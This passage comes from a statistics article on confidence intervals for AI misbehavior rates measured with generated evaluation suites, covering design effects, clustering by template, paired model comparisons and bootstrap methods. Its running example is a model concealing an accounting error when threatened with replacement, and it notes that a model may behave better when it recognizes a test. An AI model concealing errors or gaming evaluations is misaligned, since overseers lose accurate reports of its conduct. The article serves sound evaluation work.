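Kaur also warns against treating the effective sample size as a real count, because it matches the variance of the estimated rate but not the full distribution of possible results. Scaling a suite's results to an effective size of 78 can give 7.8 misbehaviors, which is not a possible count. Formulas that require whole numbers of independent trials, such as exact binomial intervals, can therefore mislead if a researcher puts 78 into them. Kaur recommends modeling the correlation directly, for example with a beta-binomial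 model, in which each template has its own misbehavior rate.

### What ρ means for yes/no results

Let θ be a template's own misbehavior rate, meaning the share of all the variants the generator could write for it in which the model would misbehave. Across templates, θ averages p. Once we know θ, the results of the individual variants are independent, like tosses of the same biased coin. The model misbehaves in two given variants with probability θ², which across templates averages to the mean of θ². The covariance is this mean minus p², which is the variance of θ. Dividing by the variance of one result gives

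ρ = Var(θ) / p(1 − p)

The variance of θ is largest, at p(1 − p), when every template has a rate of either 0 or 1, and ρ is then 1. The variance is zero when all templates have the same rate. So ρ is the share of the variance in results that lies between templates.

A rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.5 could arise, for example, if the model misbehaved in 55% of the variants of two templates out of every eleven and never in the other nine. In this statistical model, ρ can't be negative because a variance can't be negative. The change-log pair had a negative correlation because its two versions weren't interchangeable draws from one template. A researcher wrote them to differ in one respect that mattered.

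Nobody observes θ, but the observed rate in each template estimates it. Suppose that the 200 misbehaviors fall as follows. In four templates the model misbehaves in 35 of the 50 variants, in six templates it misbehaves in 10 of 50, and in the remaining 30 it never does. The standard estimate, which comes from the analysis of variance, takes four steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the 40 observed rates around 0.1. The squared differences are 0.36 for each of the four templates, and 0.01 for each of the other 36. They add up to 1.8, and dividing by 39 gives 0.0462.
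2. Calculate the variance within templates. A rate of 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, a rate of 0.2 gives 0.16, and a rate of 0 gives 0. The average over all 40 templates is 0.045. Multiplying by 50/49, because each rate comes from only 50 results, gives 0.0459.
3. Subtract the part of the first variance that is due to chance. Even templates with identical θ would show somewhat different rates in 50 variants, with a variance of 0.0459/50 = 0.0009. This leaves 0.0452 between templates.
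4. Divide the variance between templates by the total, 0.0452/(0.0452 + 0.0459), to get a ρ of 0.50.

The third step hardly matters here, but if each template had only five variants, the chance part would be about 0.009, and leaving it in would make ρ noticeably too high.

This method was designed for continuous measurements, but according to *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a study of household health in Tanzania, it also performs well for yes/no outcomes. The estimate can be slightly negative when the templates differ less than chance would predict, and Bay and Yearick recommend setting it to zero in that case.

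The larger problem is the estimate's imprecision, which depends mainly on the number of templates. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, a guide to medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to treatments, notes that such estimates are often very imprecise when there are few clusters (here, templates). The 0.50 is a rough figure because it comes from 40 templates, of which ten show any misbehavior.

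Software can also report ρ on a different scale. A logistic model with a separate effect for each template works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Its ρ is typically σ²/(σ² + π²/3), where σ² is the variance between templates on that scale (*Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF*). *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* found that this ρ was much larger than the ordinary one for clinical events in records of British diabetes patients. The design effect formula for a misbehavior rate needs the ordinary ρ, calculated from the proportions.

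### The ceiling on what variants can add

Dividing the top and bottom of Km/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) by m gives another form of the effective sample size:

n_eff = K / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Adding variants shrinks only the second term of the denominator, so the effective sample size cannot exceed K/ρ, however many variants the generator writes. For 40 templates, the ceiling is 400 at ρ = 0.1, 80 at ρ = 0.5 and 54 at ρ = 0.74.

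At ρ = 0.5, the suite of 2,000 scenarios has an effective sample size of 78, and adding variants of the same templates cannot raise it above 80. With 200 variants of each template, or 8,000 scenarios in total, it is 79.6. For the larger suite, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.34 points, but the correct figure is 3.36, compared with 3.39 for the suite of 2,000. A suite of 80 scenarios, each from its own template, would be slightly more precise than either.

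The effective sample size reaches half its ceiling when m, the number of variants per template, is (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is nine at ρ = 0.1 and one at ρ = 0.5. Each variant after that adds little. Bay and Yearick calculate that at ρ = 0.1 the tenth member of a group adds about a quarter of an independent case, and the hundredth less than a hundredth. Qiu measured a ρ of 0.74 for math templates. At that value, going from five problems per template to ten doubles the number of problems to run and reduces the standard error by about 2%.

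### Unequal templates and hidden groups

Models rarely generate groups of equal size unless asked to. For example, GPT-4's continuations of Kafka's story formed groups of very unequal size.

The general formula covers this case too. A template with m_k variants contributes m_k correlations of 1 and m_k(m_k − 1) correlations of ρ. Adding these up over all templates gives the same design effect as before, 1 + (m* − 1)ρ, with a different group size:

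m* = (sum of the squared template sizes) / n

This is the average size of the template that a randomly chosen scenario belongs to. It is larger than the ordinary average whenever the sizes differ, because larger templates contribute more scenarios. Textbook versions often use the ordinary average, as *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* does, which understates the design effect when sizes vary widely.

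For example, suppose four of the 40 templates have 320 variants each and the other 36 have 20 each. The suite still has 2,000 scenarios and an ordinary average of 50 per template, but m* is 212. At ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 106.5, so the effective sample size is 19, compared with 78 if every template had 50 variants.

Most of this loss is avoidable. If the researcher calculates a rate for each template and averages the 40 rates, the effective sample size returns to about 77, because a template with 20 variants then has the same weight as one with 320. However, the new average measures how often the model misbehaves in a typical template rather than in a typical scenario of the suite.

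Groups can also extend across templates. The vineyard scenario has a different structure, so a researcher would probably give it its own template, even if the model conceals its mistake there for the same reason as at Harrow Freight. Suppose that the 40 templates share ten temptations, four templates each, and that scenarios with the same temptation but different templates have a correlation of 0.2. Each scenario then has a correlation of 0.5 with the 49 others from its template and 0.2 with the 150 from the other three templates that share its temptation. Its correlations, including 1 with itself, add up to 1 + 24.5 + 30 = 55.5, so the suite is equivalent to 36 independent cases. A researcher who groups only by template would still calculate 78.

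### Templates, scenarios and rollouts

Running each scenario several times adds a third level. The variance of a single rollout's result, p(1 − p), then has three parts:

- v_T, the variance of the templates' misbehavior rates around the overall rate
- v_S, the variance of the scenarios' rates around the rate of their template
- v_R, the variance of single rollouts around the rate of their scenario

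With K templates, m scenarios per template and r rollouts per scenario, each level has its own variance formula:

| Estimated rate | Variance |
|---|---|
| One scenario's rate | v_R / r |
| One template's rate | v_S / m + v_R / (mr) |
| The whole suite's rate | v_T / K + v_S / (Km) + v_R / (Kmr) |

The last formula treats the templates as a sample from a much larger supply. For benchmarks, Qiu uses a version with the same three parts and adds corrections for when the supply of sources or problems is small.

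At a rate of 10%, the total variance of 0.09 might divide into 0.045 between templates, 0.009 between scenarios and 0.036 between rollouts. With one rollout per scenario, the suite of 2,000 scenarios from 40 templates then has a variance of 0.045/40 + 0.009/2,000 + 0.036/2,000, or 0.0011475. The standard error is 3.39 points, the same as before, because ρ is 0.045/0.09 = 0.5. About 98% of the variance comes from the first term, which more rollouts don't reduce. Five rollouts per scenario would give 10,000 results and a standard error of 3.37 points. A suite of 200 templates, with ten scenarios each and one rollout per scenario, would give only 2,000 results but a standard error of 1.57 points.

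Repeated rollouts are more useful when the scenarios are independent. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking each one many times reduces the variance by up to two thirds.

Bay and Yearick analyzed records of language models attempting each of a set of math problems 10,000 times. Attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6, so for estimating a model's overall accuracy, 10,000 attempts at one problem gave about as much information as two independent ones.

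In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge each item ten times and found a similar pattern. On one set of 150 items, the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Both studies used short tasks with one correct answer. In a tool such as Bloom, another model also generates new user messages in every rollout, so repeated rollouts of a scenario may differ more.

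A researcher needs at least two rollouts for some scenarios to separate v_S from v_R. But with 2,000 scenarios and one rollout each, the researcher can calculate the standard error without separating them, because the formula divides both by 2,000.

### Dividing a budget between templates and variants

New templates give more information than new variants, but they usually take more work because someone has to invent a new situation and check that it is new. Survey researchers have a classical rule for this trade-off.

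Let a be the cost of a new template and b the cost of each variant, including the cost of running and judging it. A suite costs K(a + bm), and its variance is p(1 − p)/K times ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. When we multiply the cost by the variance, K cancels out, so the best m is the same for a large budget as for a small one. It is the value that makes (a + bm)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) as small as possible. Multiplied out, this has only two terms that depend on m: bρm, which grows with m, and a(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

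m = √((a / b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a template costs $20 of a researcher's time and a variant costs $0.50 to write, run and judge, the suite of 40 templates and 2,000 scenarios costs $1,800. At ρ = 0.5, the best number of variants per template, m, is √40, or about 6. The same $1,800 pays for 78 templates with six variants each. This suite has 468 scenarios, but it is equivalent to 134 independent cases instead of 78, and its standard error is 2.6 points instead of 3.4.

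The exact choice of m isn't critical. For the same budget, three variants per template give an effective sample size of about 125 and twelve give about 127, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough for planning.

The best number of variants per template also depends on their relative cost. If inventing a template costs the same as running a variant, a/b is 1, and the rule gives one variant per template at ρ = 0.5 and three at ρ = 0.1. That would favor setting Bloom's diversity at or near its maximum. But the rule assumes that every additional template is as different from the others as the first 40 were. If the generator keeps reusing a few plots, this assumption fails, and a suite of 78 templates will contain fewer than 78 distinct ones.

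The rule also requires a value of ρ before the suite exists. A pilot can supply one, but it may take too many model calls to be worthwhile for a single evaluation. Qiu's pilot on math problems took 2,560 model calls, while the evaluation it was meant to plan needed only 1,600. Qiu concludes that a pilot is worthwhile when a researcher can reuse its ρ for many evaluations, or when earlier results already exist. Reusing ρ works only if it stays about the same from one evaluation to the next.

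### Why ρ changes from model to model

ρ describes a particular model, behavior and suite together, so a researcher can't look it up once for a suite and apply it to every model. Suppose that two models each misbehave in 200 of the 2,000 scenarios. The first model's misbehaviors are scattered over the 40 templates as chance would scatter them. Its ρ is about 0, and the suite is worth 2,000 cases. The second model misbehaves in 45 of the 50 variants of four templates and in one variant each of 20 others. Its ρ is about 0.79, and the same suite is worth about 50 cases. Both models have a rate of 10%, but the correct interval is 8.7% to 11.3% for the first and about 1.7% to 18.3% for the second.

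The true correlation can also differ widely between models. When Zhang and Martinez gave the seven models the same items and the same prompt, the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.89, with no apparent relation to model size. Qiu compared 129 AI systems on one set of 500 coding tasks and found that most had a ρ between 0.007 and 0.073 for tasks from the same repository. With 50 tasks per repository, the design effect would be 1.3 at the lower end and 4.6 at the upper end. Qiu's pilot on these tasks predicted precision well for a typical system but not for each individual system.

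The design effect can also depend on the behavior being measured. A researcher could judge the same 2,000 transcripts for two behaviors, such as concealing an error and flattering the user. Concealment might depend almost entirely on the template, while flattery might depend on how the simulated user phrases a request. The two rates would then need different design effects.

ρ can also change simply because the misbehavior rate does. Suppose that a developer retrains a model with a rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.5, and that the new version misbehaves exactly half as often in every template. The ranking of the templates is the same as before. But the variance of the template rates falls to a quarter, from 0.045 to 0.011, while p(1 − p) falls only from 0.09 to 0.0475. The new ρ is 0.24, and the suite that was worth 78 cases for the old version is worth about 159 for the new one.

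## Which population the rate is meant to describe

The design effect reduces the suite of 2,000 scenarios to 78 cases because it treats the 40 templates as a sample from a larger supply. Whether that is right depends on what a researcher wants the 10% to describe. The case for the correction rests on three premises:

1. Results agree within a template, so a model that misbehaves in one variant is more likely to misbehave in the others.
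2. The templates in the suite are a sample of those that could have been in it.
3. The reported interval is a claim about that wider set of templates.

If all three premises hold, a repeat of the study would use 40 new templates and the rate would change with them, so the interval must reflect the number of templates. But any of the premises can fail, and the correct standard error for the same 200 misbehaviors ranges from 0.4 to 3.4 points depending on which do.

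### When variants don't agree

For some behaviors, perhaps including flattery, ρ may be close to zero, in which case the binomial interval is nearly right without the correction.

With 50 variants per template, though, the standard error grows by less than 10% only if ρ is below about 0.004. Even if ρ is zero, an estimate of it from 40 templates with 50 variants each will typically be off by about 0.005. An estimate near zero therefore can't show that the correction is unnecessary, but it suggests that the standard error would grow by no more than about 20%.

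### How the researcher drew the scenarios

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need for a correction depends on how researchers sampled their data and assigned treatments, so agreement within templates isn't enough to decide the matter. Suppose an economist estimates average income from people drawn at random from a country. Incomes within a region are alike, so a standard error clustered by region will be larger than the ordinary one. But the economist drew each person separately, so the ordinary one is correct. The clustered one would be correct if the economist had first drawn a few regions and then people within them, because the sample would miss most regions.

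In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a simulated treatment that helps in half of 100 groups and does equal harm in the other half. They drew a random 1% of the population 10,000 times. The ordinary confidence intervals were accurate, and the clustered ones were much too wide. In one sample, the clustered standard error was 25 times the ordinary one.

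A researcher can also build a suite in two ways. In the first, the generator writes 40 templates and then 50 variants of each, as Bloom does at a low diversity setting. In the second, the researcher sends 2,000 separate requests to a generator that produces only 40 plots, all equally likely. The two suites could look almost identical, with about 50 scenarios per plot and a ρ of 0.5. But the standard error is 3.39 points for the first suite and 0.67 for the second, because each scenario in the second is a separate draw from everything the generator would write.

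The second suite's narrow interval describes a generator with 40 plots. The rate could be quite different for a generator with 10,000, so the narrow interval doesn't make the suite better. Nobody can tell from the results which interval is right. Abadie and colleagues show that the data contain no information about whether the sampling was clustered, so a report has to state how the generator produced the scenarios.

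The same question applies to temptations. The earlier calculation found only 36 independent cases because the 40 templates shared ten temptations. That assumed the generator had in effect drawn the temptations first. If the generator wrote each template in a separate request, grouping by template is enough.

Many cases fall in between. Abadie and colleagues estimate the effect of attending college on earnings from a census sample of 2.6 million people. The ordinary standard error is 0.0012, and clustering by state raises it to 0.0269. They argue that the first is too small and the second far too large, because the sample covers every US state. Their own method gives 0.0035. For a suite, suppose the generator could write only 80 templates and the researcher used 40 of them. The variance from templates is then halved, and the standard error is 2.4 points instead of 3.4.

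When a researcher changes something in the scenarios to see its effect, it matters which variants get the change. Suppose the sentence "Joan Pratt reads the change log every evening," or an equivalent, goes into every variant of 20 templates and no variant of the other 20. The researcher is then comparing 20 templates with 20 others, and must cluster by template even if only these 40 templates are of interest. Adding the sentence to half the variants of every template avoids the problem. Petri Bloom's named variations work similarly, since the tool applies each one to every base scenario.

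A person may also have chosen the templates deliberately, for instance to cover every temptation on a list. The list itself can then be the population, because the templates were not drawn at random. This argument is weaker when a model wrote the templates, because running the generator again would produce different ones.

### When the claim covers only the suite

If a report claims only that the model misbehaved in 10% of rollouts on this suite, the templates and scenarios count as fixed, and only the randomness of the rollouts contributes to the standard error. The table shows how the standard error depends on the claim for a suite built from templates, with the same variances as before (0.045 between templates, 0.009 between scenarios and 0.036 between rollouts).

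| What the 10% describes | What a repeat of the study would change | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 2,000 scenarios | Rollouts | 0.42 | 9.2% to 10.8% |
| All possible variants of these 40 templates | Variants and rollouts | 0.47 | 9.1% to 10.9% |
| A supply of 80 templates, half of them in the suite | Templates (in part), variants and rollouts | 2.42 | 5.3% to 14.7% |
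| An unlimited supply of templates | Templates, variants and rollouts | 3.39 | 3.4% to 16.6% |

The binomial interval of 8.7% to 11.3% is too wide for the first two of these claims and too narrow for the others.

A claim about only the 2,000 stories in the suite is legitimate and sometimes useful. A developer who runs the same suite on every new version of a model may only want to know whether the result has changed. However, readers rarely care about those particular stories, and a sentence such as "the model conceals its errors 10% of the time when threatened with replacement" is about a kind of situation. A report that prints the 0.42 has to say that its claim covers only the stories in the suite.

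The same choice applies to everything else that affects the measured rate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompt wording, judge model and temperature as fixed or random depending on the claim. In a simulation where all of these varied, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 42% of the time with few test items and 7% with many. Adding items narrowed the interval around the result for one prompt and one judge, much as adding variants narrows it around the result for 40 templates.

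Messing also had three judge models classify the responses to 141 safety prompts. Disagreement about which particular items were safe accounted for 44% of the variance. A team that will use one specific judge in practice can reasonably ignore this disagreement, but a team claiming that the responses are unsafe no matter who judges them can't.

### The fixed-effect fallacy in psychology

Psychologists have long argued about the same problem. Suppose an experimenter times hundreds of people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and concludes that people read nouns faster. Testing more readers would measure the difference between these two lists more precisely, but a different 40 words might show no difference. The readers correspond to variants, and the words correspond to templates.

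According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and the psychologist Herbert Clark made it widely known with his 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A "fixed effect" is a factor whose values in the study are the only ones of interest, while a "random" factor's values are a sample from a larger set. The fallacy is to treat words as fixed in the analysis and then draw conclusions about words in general.

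Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same practice in experiments that use pictures of people. Tests of implicit attitudes, for example, show participants particular African American and White faces chosen from many possible ones, but the analysis seldom accounts for that choice. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd explain that such results extend to new participants only if those participants see exactly the same pictures.

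Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that a study needs several examples of a category whenever the examples might differ. A suite with 2,000 variants of a single template would not meet this requirement. The researcher also couldn't use it to estimate how much templates differ, so no formula could produce an interval for templates in general.

In *The Generalizability Crisis*, Tal Yarkoni argues that psychologists routinely make broad verbal claims that their statistical models don't support, because the models ignore variation between tasks, experimenters and research sites as well as between stimuli.

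The error can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should. But they also found the corrected tests very conservative when the words differed little, which corresponds to a ρ near zero.

Schuurman (2011) summarizes a further objection to Clark's argument, made by Raaijmakers and colleagues. They pointed out that experimenters often don't choose words at random. Instead, they match the two lists or rotate the same words through every condition, and if they do this carefully, the ordinary analysis is enough. This reply works for comparisons, since matching stops one condition from getting the easier words. But it doesn't help with a single misbehavior rate, which has no conditions to match, and it doesn't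 show that new words would give the same result.

Daniël Lakens objected to Yarkoni on different grounds. He argued that many experiments test whether a theory's prediction holds and don't try to estimate an average over some population of stimuli. Some safety claims are also of this kind.

### Showing that a behavior can occur

If a researcher claims only that a model can conceal an accounting error when it faces replacement, one genuine transcript is enough, regardless of how many scenarios or templates the suite contains.

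Kaur treats whether a model is capable of a harmful behavior as a separate question from how often the harm occurs. If the test procedure produces a false positive with probability ε, a reproduced hit is 1/ε times as likely from a model capable of the behavior as from one that is not. At an ε of 2%, the hit favors capability by a factor of 50. When the behavior is rare, a clean result barely changes the odds (a factor close to 1), because a capable model will usually produce one too.

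Templates still matter for the size of ε. The Harrow Freight instructions might contain a line letting the assistant fix small errors on its own. A judge model that overlooked this line would wrongly count the correction as concealment, probably in all 50 variants. Five hits from five templates are therefore better evidence that the behavior is real than fifty hits from one template, which can all come from a single mistake.

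### Comparing two models on the same suite

Suppose that a developer runs an old model, A, and a new one, B, through the same suite. Write their misbehavior rates in template k as

θ_Ak = p_A + t_k + a_k

θ_Bk = p_B + t_k + b_k

Here p_A and p_B are the models' overall rates, and t_k is the extra temptation that the template offers to both models. The terms a_k and b_k are each model's own reaction to the template. Subtracting one line from the other gives

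θ_Ak − θ_Bk = (p_A − p_B) + (a_k − b_k)

The shared effect t_k cancels, so if the generator happened to write unusually tempting templates, both rates would be too high but their difference would not. Averaged over K templates, the difference has variance Var(a_k − b_k)/K plus the within-template noise from both models.

Miller makes the same point for individual questions. An unpaired analysis adds the variances of the two models' scores, while a paired analysis also subtracts twice their covariance. In Miller's example, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third.

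For a suite, the calculation can start from the rate in each template. Suppose that A misbehaves in 200 scenarios and B in 100, as follows:

| Number of templates | A misbehaves in | B misbehaves in | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 35 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |

A's rate is 10%, with a standard error of 3.4 points, and B's is 5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.4² + 1.7²) = 3.8 points. The 95% interval for the 5-point improvement runs from −2.4 to 12.4 points, so the comparison looks inconclusive.

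The paired analysis uses the 40 differences in the last column. Their standard deviation is 10.7 points, and dividing by √40 gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The interval is now 1.7 to 8.3, which excludes zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the uneven improvement, which is about 35 points in four templates and zero in 30. Adding templates would reduce this uncertainty, but adding variants of the same templates wouldn't. If the developer cares only about these 40 templates, the differences between templates no longer add uncertainty, and the standard error is about 0.6 points.

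Pairing doesn't always narrow the interval. If B's 100 misbehaviors had fallen in ten templates where A never misbehaved, the paired standard error would be 4.1 points, larger than the 3.8 from the unpaired formula. The paired figure would be correct, because both models faced the same templates and reacted to them in opposite ways. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even across unrelated models, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. This is plausible for two versions of one model, which may well misbehave on the same templates, but less certain for models from different developers.

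Comparisons between models may also carry over to new situations better than rates do. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on scenarios in which each of two options reflected a different cultural value. The models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale depending on role, topic, language or temperature, but their ranking largely held. Didenko and colleagues also describe a study of nine models in five deployment contexts, where the broad order was stable but the finer ranking was not. Neither study measured misbehavior, but both suggest that a large gap between two models is more likely to survive a change of suite than a gap of a few points.

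### Claiming a rate in deployment

The most ambitious claim is that a model will misbehave 10% of the time in real use. A correct clustered interval doesn't support this, even with many templates. The interval reflects differences among the templates in the suite, so it applies only to templates that the same generator would write from the same brief. If the generator never writes a certain kind of situation, that kind affects neither the observed rate nor the standard error.

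For example, suppose that 80% of the relevant situations in deployment resemble what the generator writes and 20% don't. The clustered interval for the first group is 3.4% to 16.6%. The suite has no data on the second group, so its rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 2.7% to 33.3%, even if the interval for the first group is right.

Adding templates doesn't solve this. With 4,000 templates and one scenario from each, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, but we would know no more about the second group. A second generator might produce some of the missing situations, though its plots would probably overlap with the first's.

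The suite's mix of situations also differs from that of real use, usually on purpose. Researchers write scenarios to tempt a model, and few real bookkeeping sessions include both a threat of replacement and an error to hide. If one session in 10,000 does, and the model misbehaves in 10% of those, this temptation leads to misbehavior in one session in 100,000. Calculating a deployment rate requires an estimate of how often each kind of situation arises, which has to come from outside the suite, such as from records of actual use.

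Kaur makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A measured harm rate depends on the model, how testers provoke it, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling method, so the rate can change even when the model does not. Statistical power is only one of Kaur's three requirements for predicting behavior in deployment. The test inputs must also represent those the model will receive there, and good behavior on the test must reflect a general property of the model. A model that behaves better because it recognizes a test would fail the last requirement, and the clustered interval would not reveal this.

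## Standard errors and intervals when scenarios share a template

To generalize beyond the templates in a suite, researchers need a standard error that reflects how much results differ between templates. They can compare template averages, use a clustered standard error, resample whole templates or fit a hierarchical model. None of these requires a value of ρ in advance. The methods give nearly the same results when templates are numerous and equal in size, but they can fail badly when templates are few or very uneven.

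### Averaging within templates

Suppose that a small suite has six templates with ten variants each, and that the model misbehaves in 12 of the 60 scenarios:

| Template | Misbehaviors | Rate | Difference from 0.2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| C | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| E | 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
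| F | 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The simplest method treats the six template rates as the data:

1. Calculate the rate in each template.
2. Average the six rates. They add up to 1.2, so the average is 0.2.
3. Calculate the variance of the rates. The squared differences add up to 0.26, and dividing by 5 (one less than the number of templates) gives 0.052.
4. Divide by the number of templates and take the square root. √(0.052/6) is 0.093, so the standard error is 9.3 points.
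5. Multiply by 2.57 to get the margin for a 95% interval. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because the variance is itself an estimate from only six numbers. It comes from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, one less than the number of templates.

The binomial formula would give a standard error of 5.2 points. The method needs no separate estimate of how strongly variants agree, because the spread of the six rates already reflects any agreement. If the variants were independent, the rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 points by chance, but the observed standard deviation is 23 points.

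The interval is 20% ± 23.9 points, or −3.9% to 43.9%. A rate can't be negative, so the reported interval would start at zero. The calculated lower limit is negative because the t multiplier assumes that template rates are roughly normally distributed, while these six are skewed, with two zeros and one large value.

The larger suite has less of this problem. Its 40 template rates have a variance of 0.0462, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points. With the multiplier of 2.02 for 40 templates, the interval is 3.1% to 16.9%.

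### The clustered standard error

When templates differ in size, a researcher who wants the rate over all scenarios can use a clustered standard error instead. Social scientists developed the method, and Miller recommended it for AI evaluations whose questions come in groups. For a misbehavior rate, the steps are:

1. Subtract the overall rate from every result. In the small suite, a misbehavior becomes 0.8 and a scenario without misbehavior becomes −0.2.
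2. Add up these deviations within each template. Templates A to F have totals of 4, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −2.
3. Square the totals and add them up, which gives 26.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of scenarios. √26/60 is 0.085, or 8.5 points.

As a formula, with s for a single result and s̄ for the overall rate:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over templates of (sum over variants of (s − s̄))²)

Squaring the sum of a template's deviations multiplies each deviation by every other one. The product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for two variants that both misbehave, 0.04 for two that both behave well, and −0.16 for a mixed pair. Agreement within templates therefore raises the standard error, and disagreement lowers it. If variants agree no more often than chance predicts, these products roughly cancel and leave the ordinary standard error.

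Miller compared the two standard errors on three capability tests with grouped questions, using results from Anthropic models:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

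The square of the ratio is the design effect. For DROP it is about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio for RACE-H is small partly because it has about three questions per passage, compared with 16 for DROP, but agreement within groups also differs. If all groups in a test were the same size, the ratios would imply a ρ of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H.

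Miller also suggests printing the number of groups next to the number of questions. Readers can judge the interval much better from "2,000 scenarios, 40 templates" than from "2,000 scenarios" alone. To compare two models, the researcher applies the same formula to the differences between the models' results on each scenario.

In the small suite, the clustered standard error is 8.5 points, while the template averages gave 9.3. The difference is a correction for the number of templates. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), most software uses a version that multiplies the variance of an average by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. This raises the standard error from 8.5 to 9.3 points with six templates, but would raise it by only about 1% with 40.

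### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a rate would vary by resampling the data that a researcher already has. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole templates:

1. Draw six templates at random from the six in the suite, putting each one back before the next draw. Some templates will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take all the variants of each template drawn, and calculate the misbehavior rate. If the draw is A, A, C, D, E and F, the rate is 25%.
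3. Repeat this thousands of times. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend 9,999 repetitions, or even 99,999 if the computation is cheap.
4. Use the standard deviation of the resulting rates as the standard error. For an interval, take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

For the small suite, the bootstrap standard error is 8.5 points and the interval runs from 5.0% to 38.3%. The interval can't go below zero because every resampled rate is between 0% and 100%. But if all templates are the same size, the bootstrap standard error equals the clustered one without the G/(G − 1) correction, so it is too small when there are few templates.

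Resampling single scenarios instead of templates would give about 5.2 points, the same as the binomial formula, because it breaks up the groups. Resampling templates also accounts for repeated rollouts, because all the rollouts of a template's scenarios enter the sample together. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library with a function that resamples whole clusters this way.

Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but useful when the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated, as with the ratio of two models' misbehavior rates. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, based on simulations of many kinds of small evaluation. A cluster bootstrap resamples whole templates, so a suite of 2,000 scenarios from 40 templates has only 40 units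 and is probably small in this sense.

### A hierarchical model

A hierarchical model describes how the results arise and estimates the differences between templates as part of that description. A common version for yes/no results gives template k its own misbehavior rate θ_k:

log(θ_k / (1 − θ_k)) = μ + τ_k

Here μ is the log-odds of misbehavior in a typical template, and τ_k is the amount by which template k differs from it. The model assumes that the τ_k come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The analysis then has four steps:

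1. Record the template that each scenario belongs to.
2. Fit the model, which gives estimates of μ and σ.
3. Convert these into an average misbehavior rate by averaging θ over the normal distribution of τ.
4. Repeat the conversion for many plausible values of μ and σ, as the fitting software reports them, and use the spread of the answers as the interval.

The third step is easy to forget, and converting μ directly into a rate without it can give a very different number. With μ = −3.4 and σ = 2, the typical template has a misbehavior rate of about 3%, but the average over templates is about 10%, because a few templates have much higher rates.

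The model's main advantage over the other methods is flexibility. A researcher can add a term for each scenario to handle repeated rollouts, or a term for each domain. The model also gives better estimates for single templates by moving each observed rate toward the average. In the small suite, a linear version puts template A at about 50% instead of 60%, and templates E and F at about 5% instead of 0%. The observed rates of 60% and 0% are probably somewhat extreme, since each comes from only ten results.

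These advantages depend on assumptions that the other methods avoid. MacKinnon and colleagues call the basic model, in which every pair within a group is equally correlated, almost certainly too simple. They generally prefer cluster-robust methods, which allow any pattern of correlation within a group. For example, some variants of a template could be near-copies of each other while the rest differ. Arawjo adds that small evaluations often have too little data to fit such models. With six templates, any estimate of σ is a guess, and the log-odds version has trouble with templates that show no misbehavior, since the log-odds of zero is minus infinity.

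The methods compare as follows on the small suite:

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula, ignoring templates | 5.2 | 9.9% to 30.1% |
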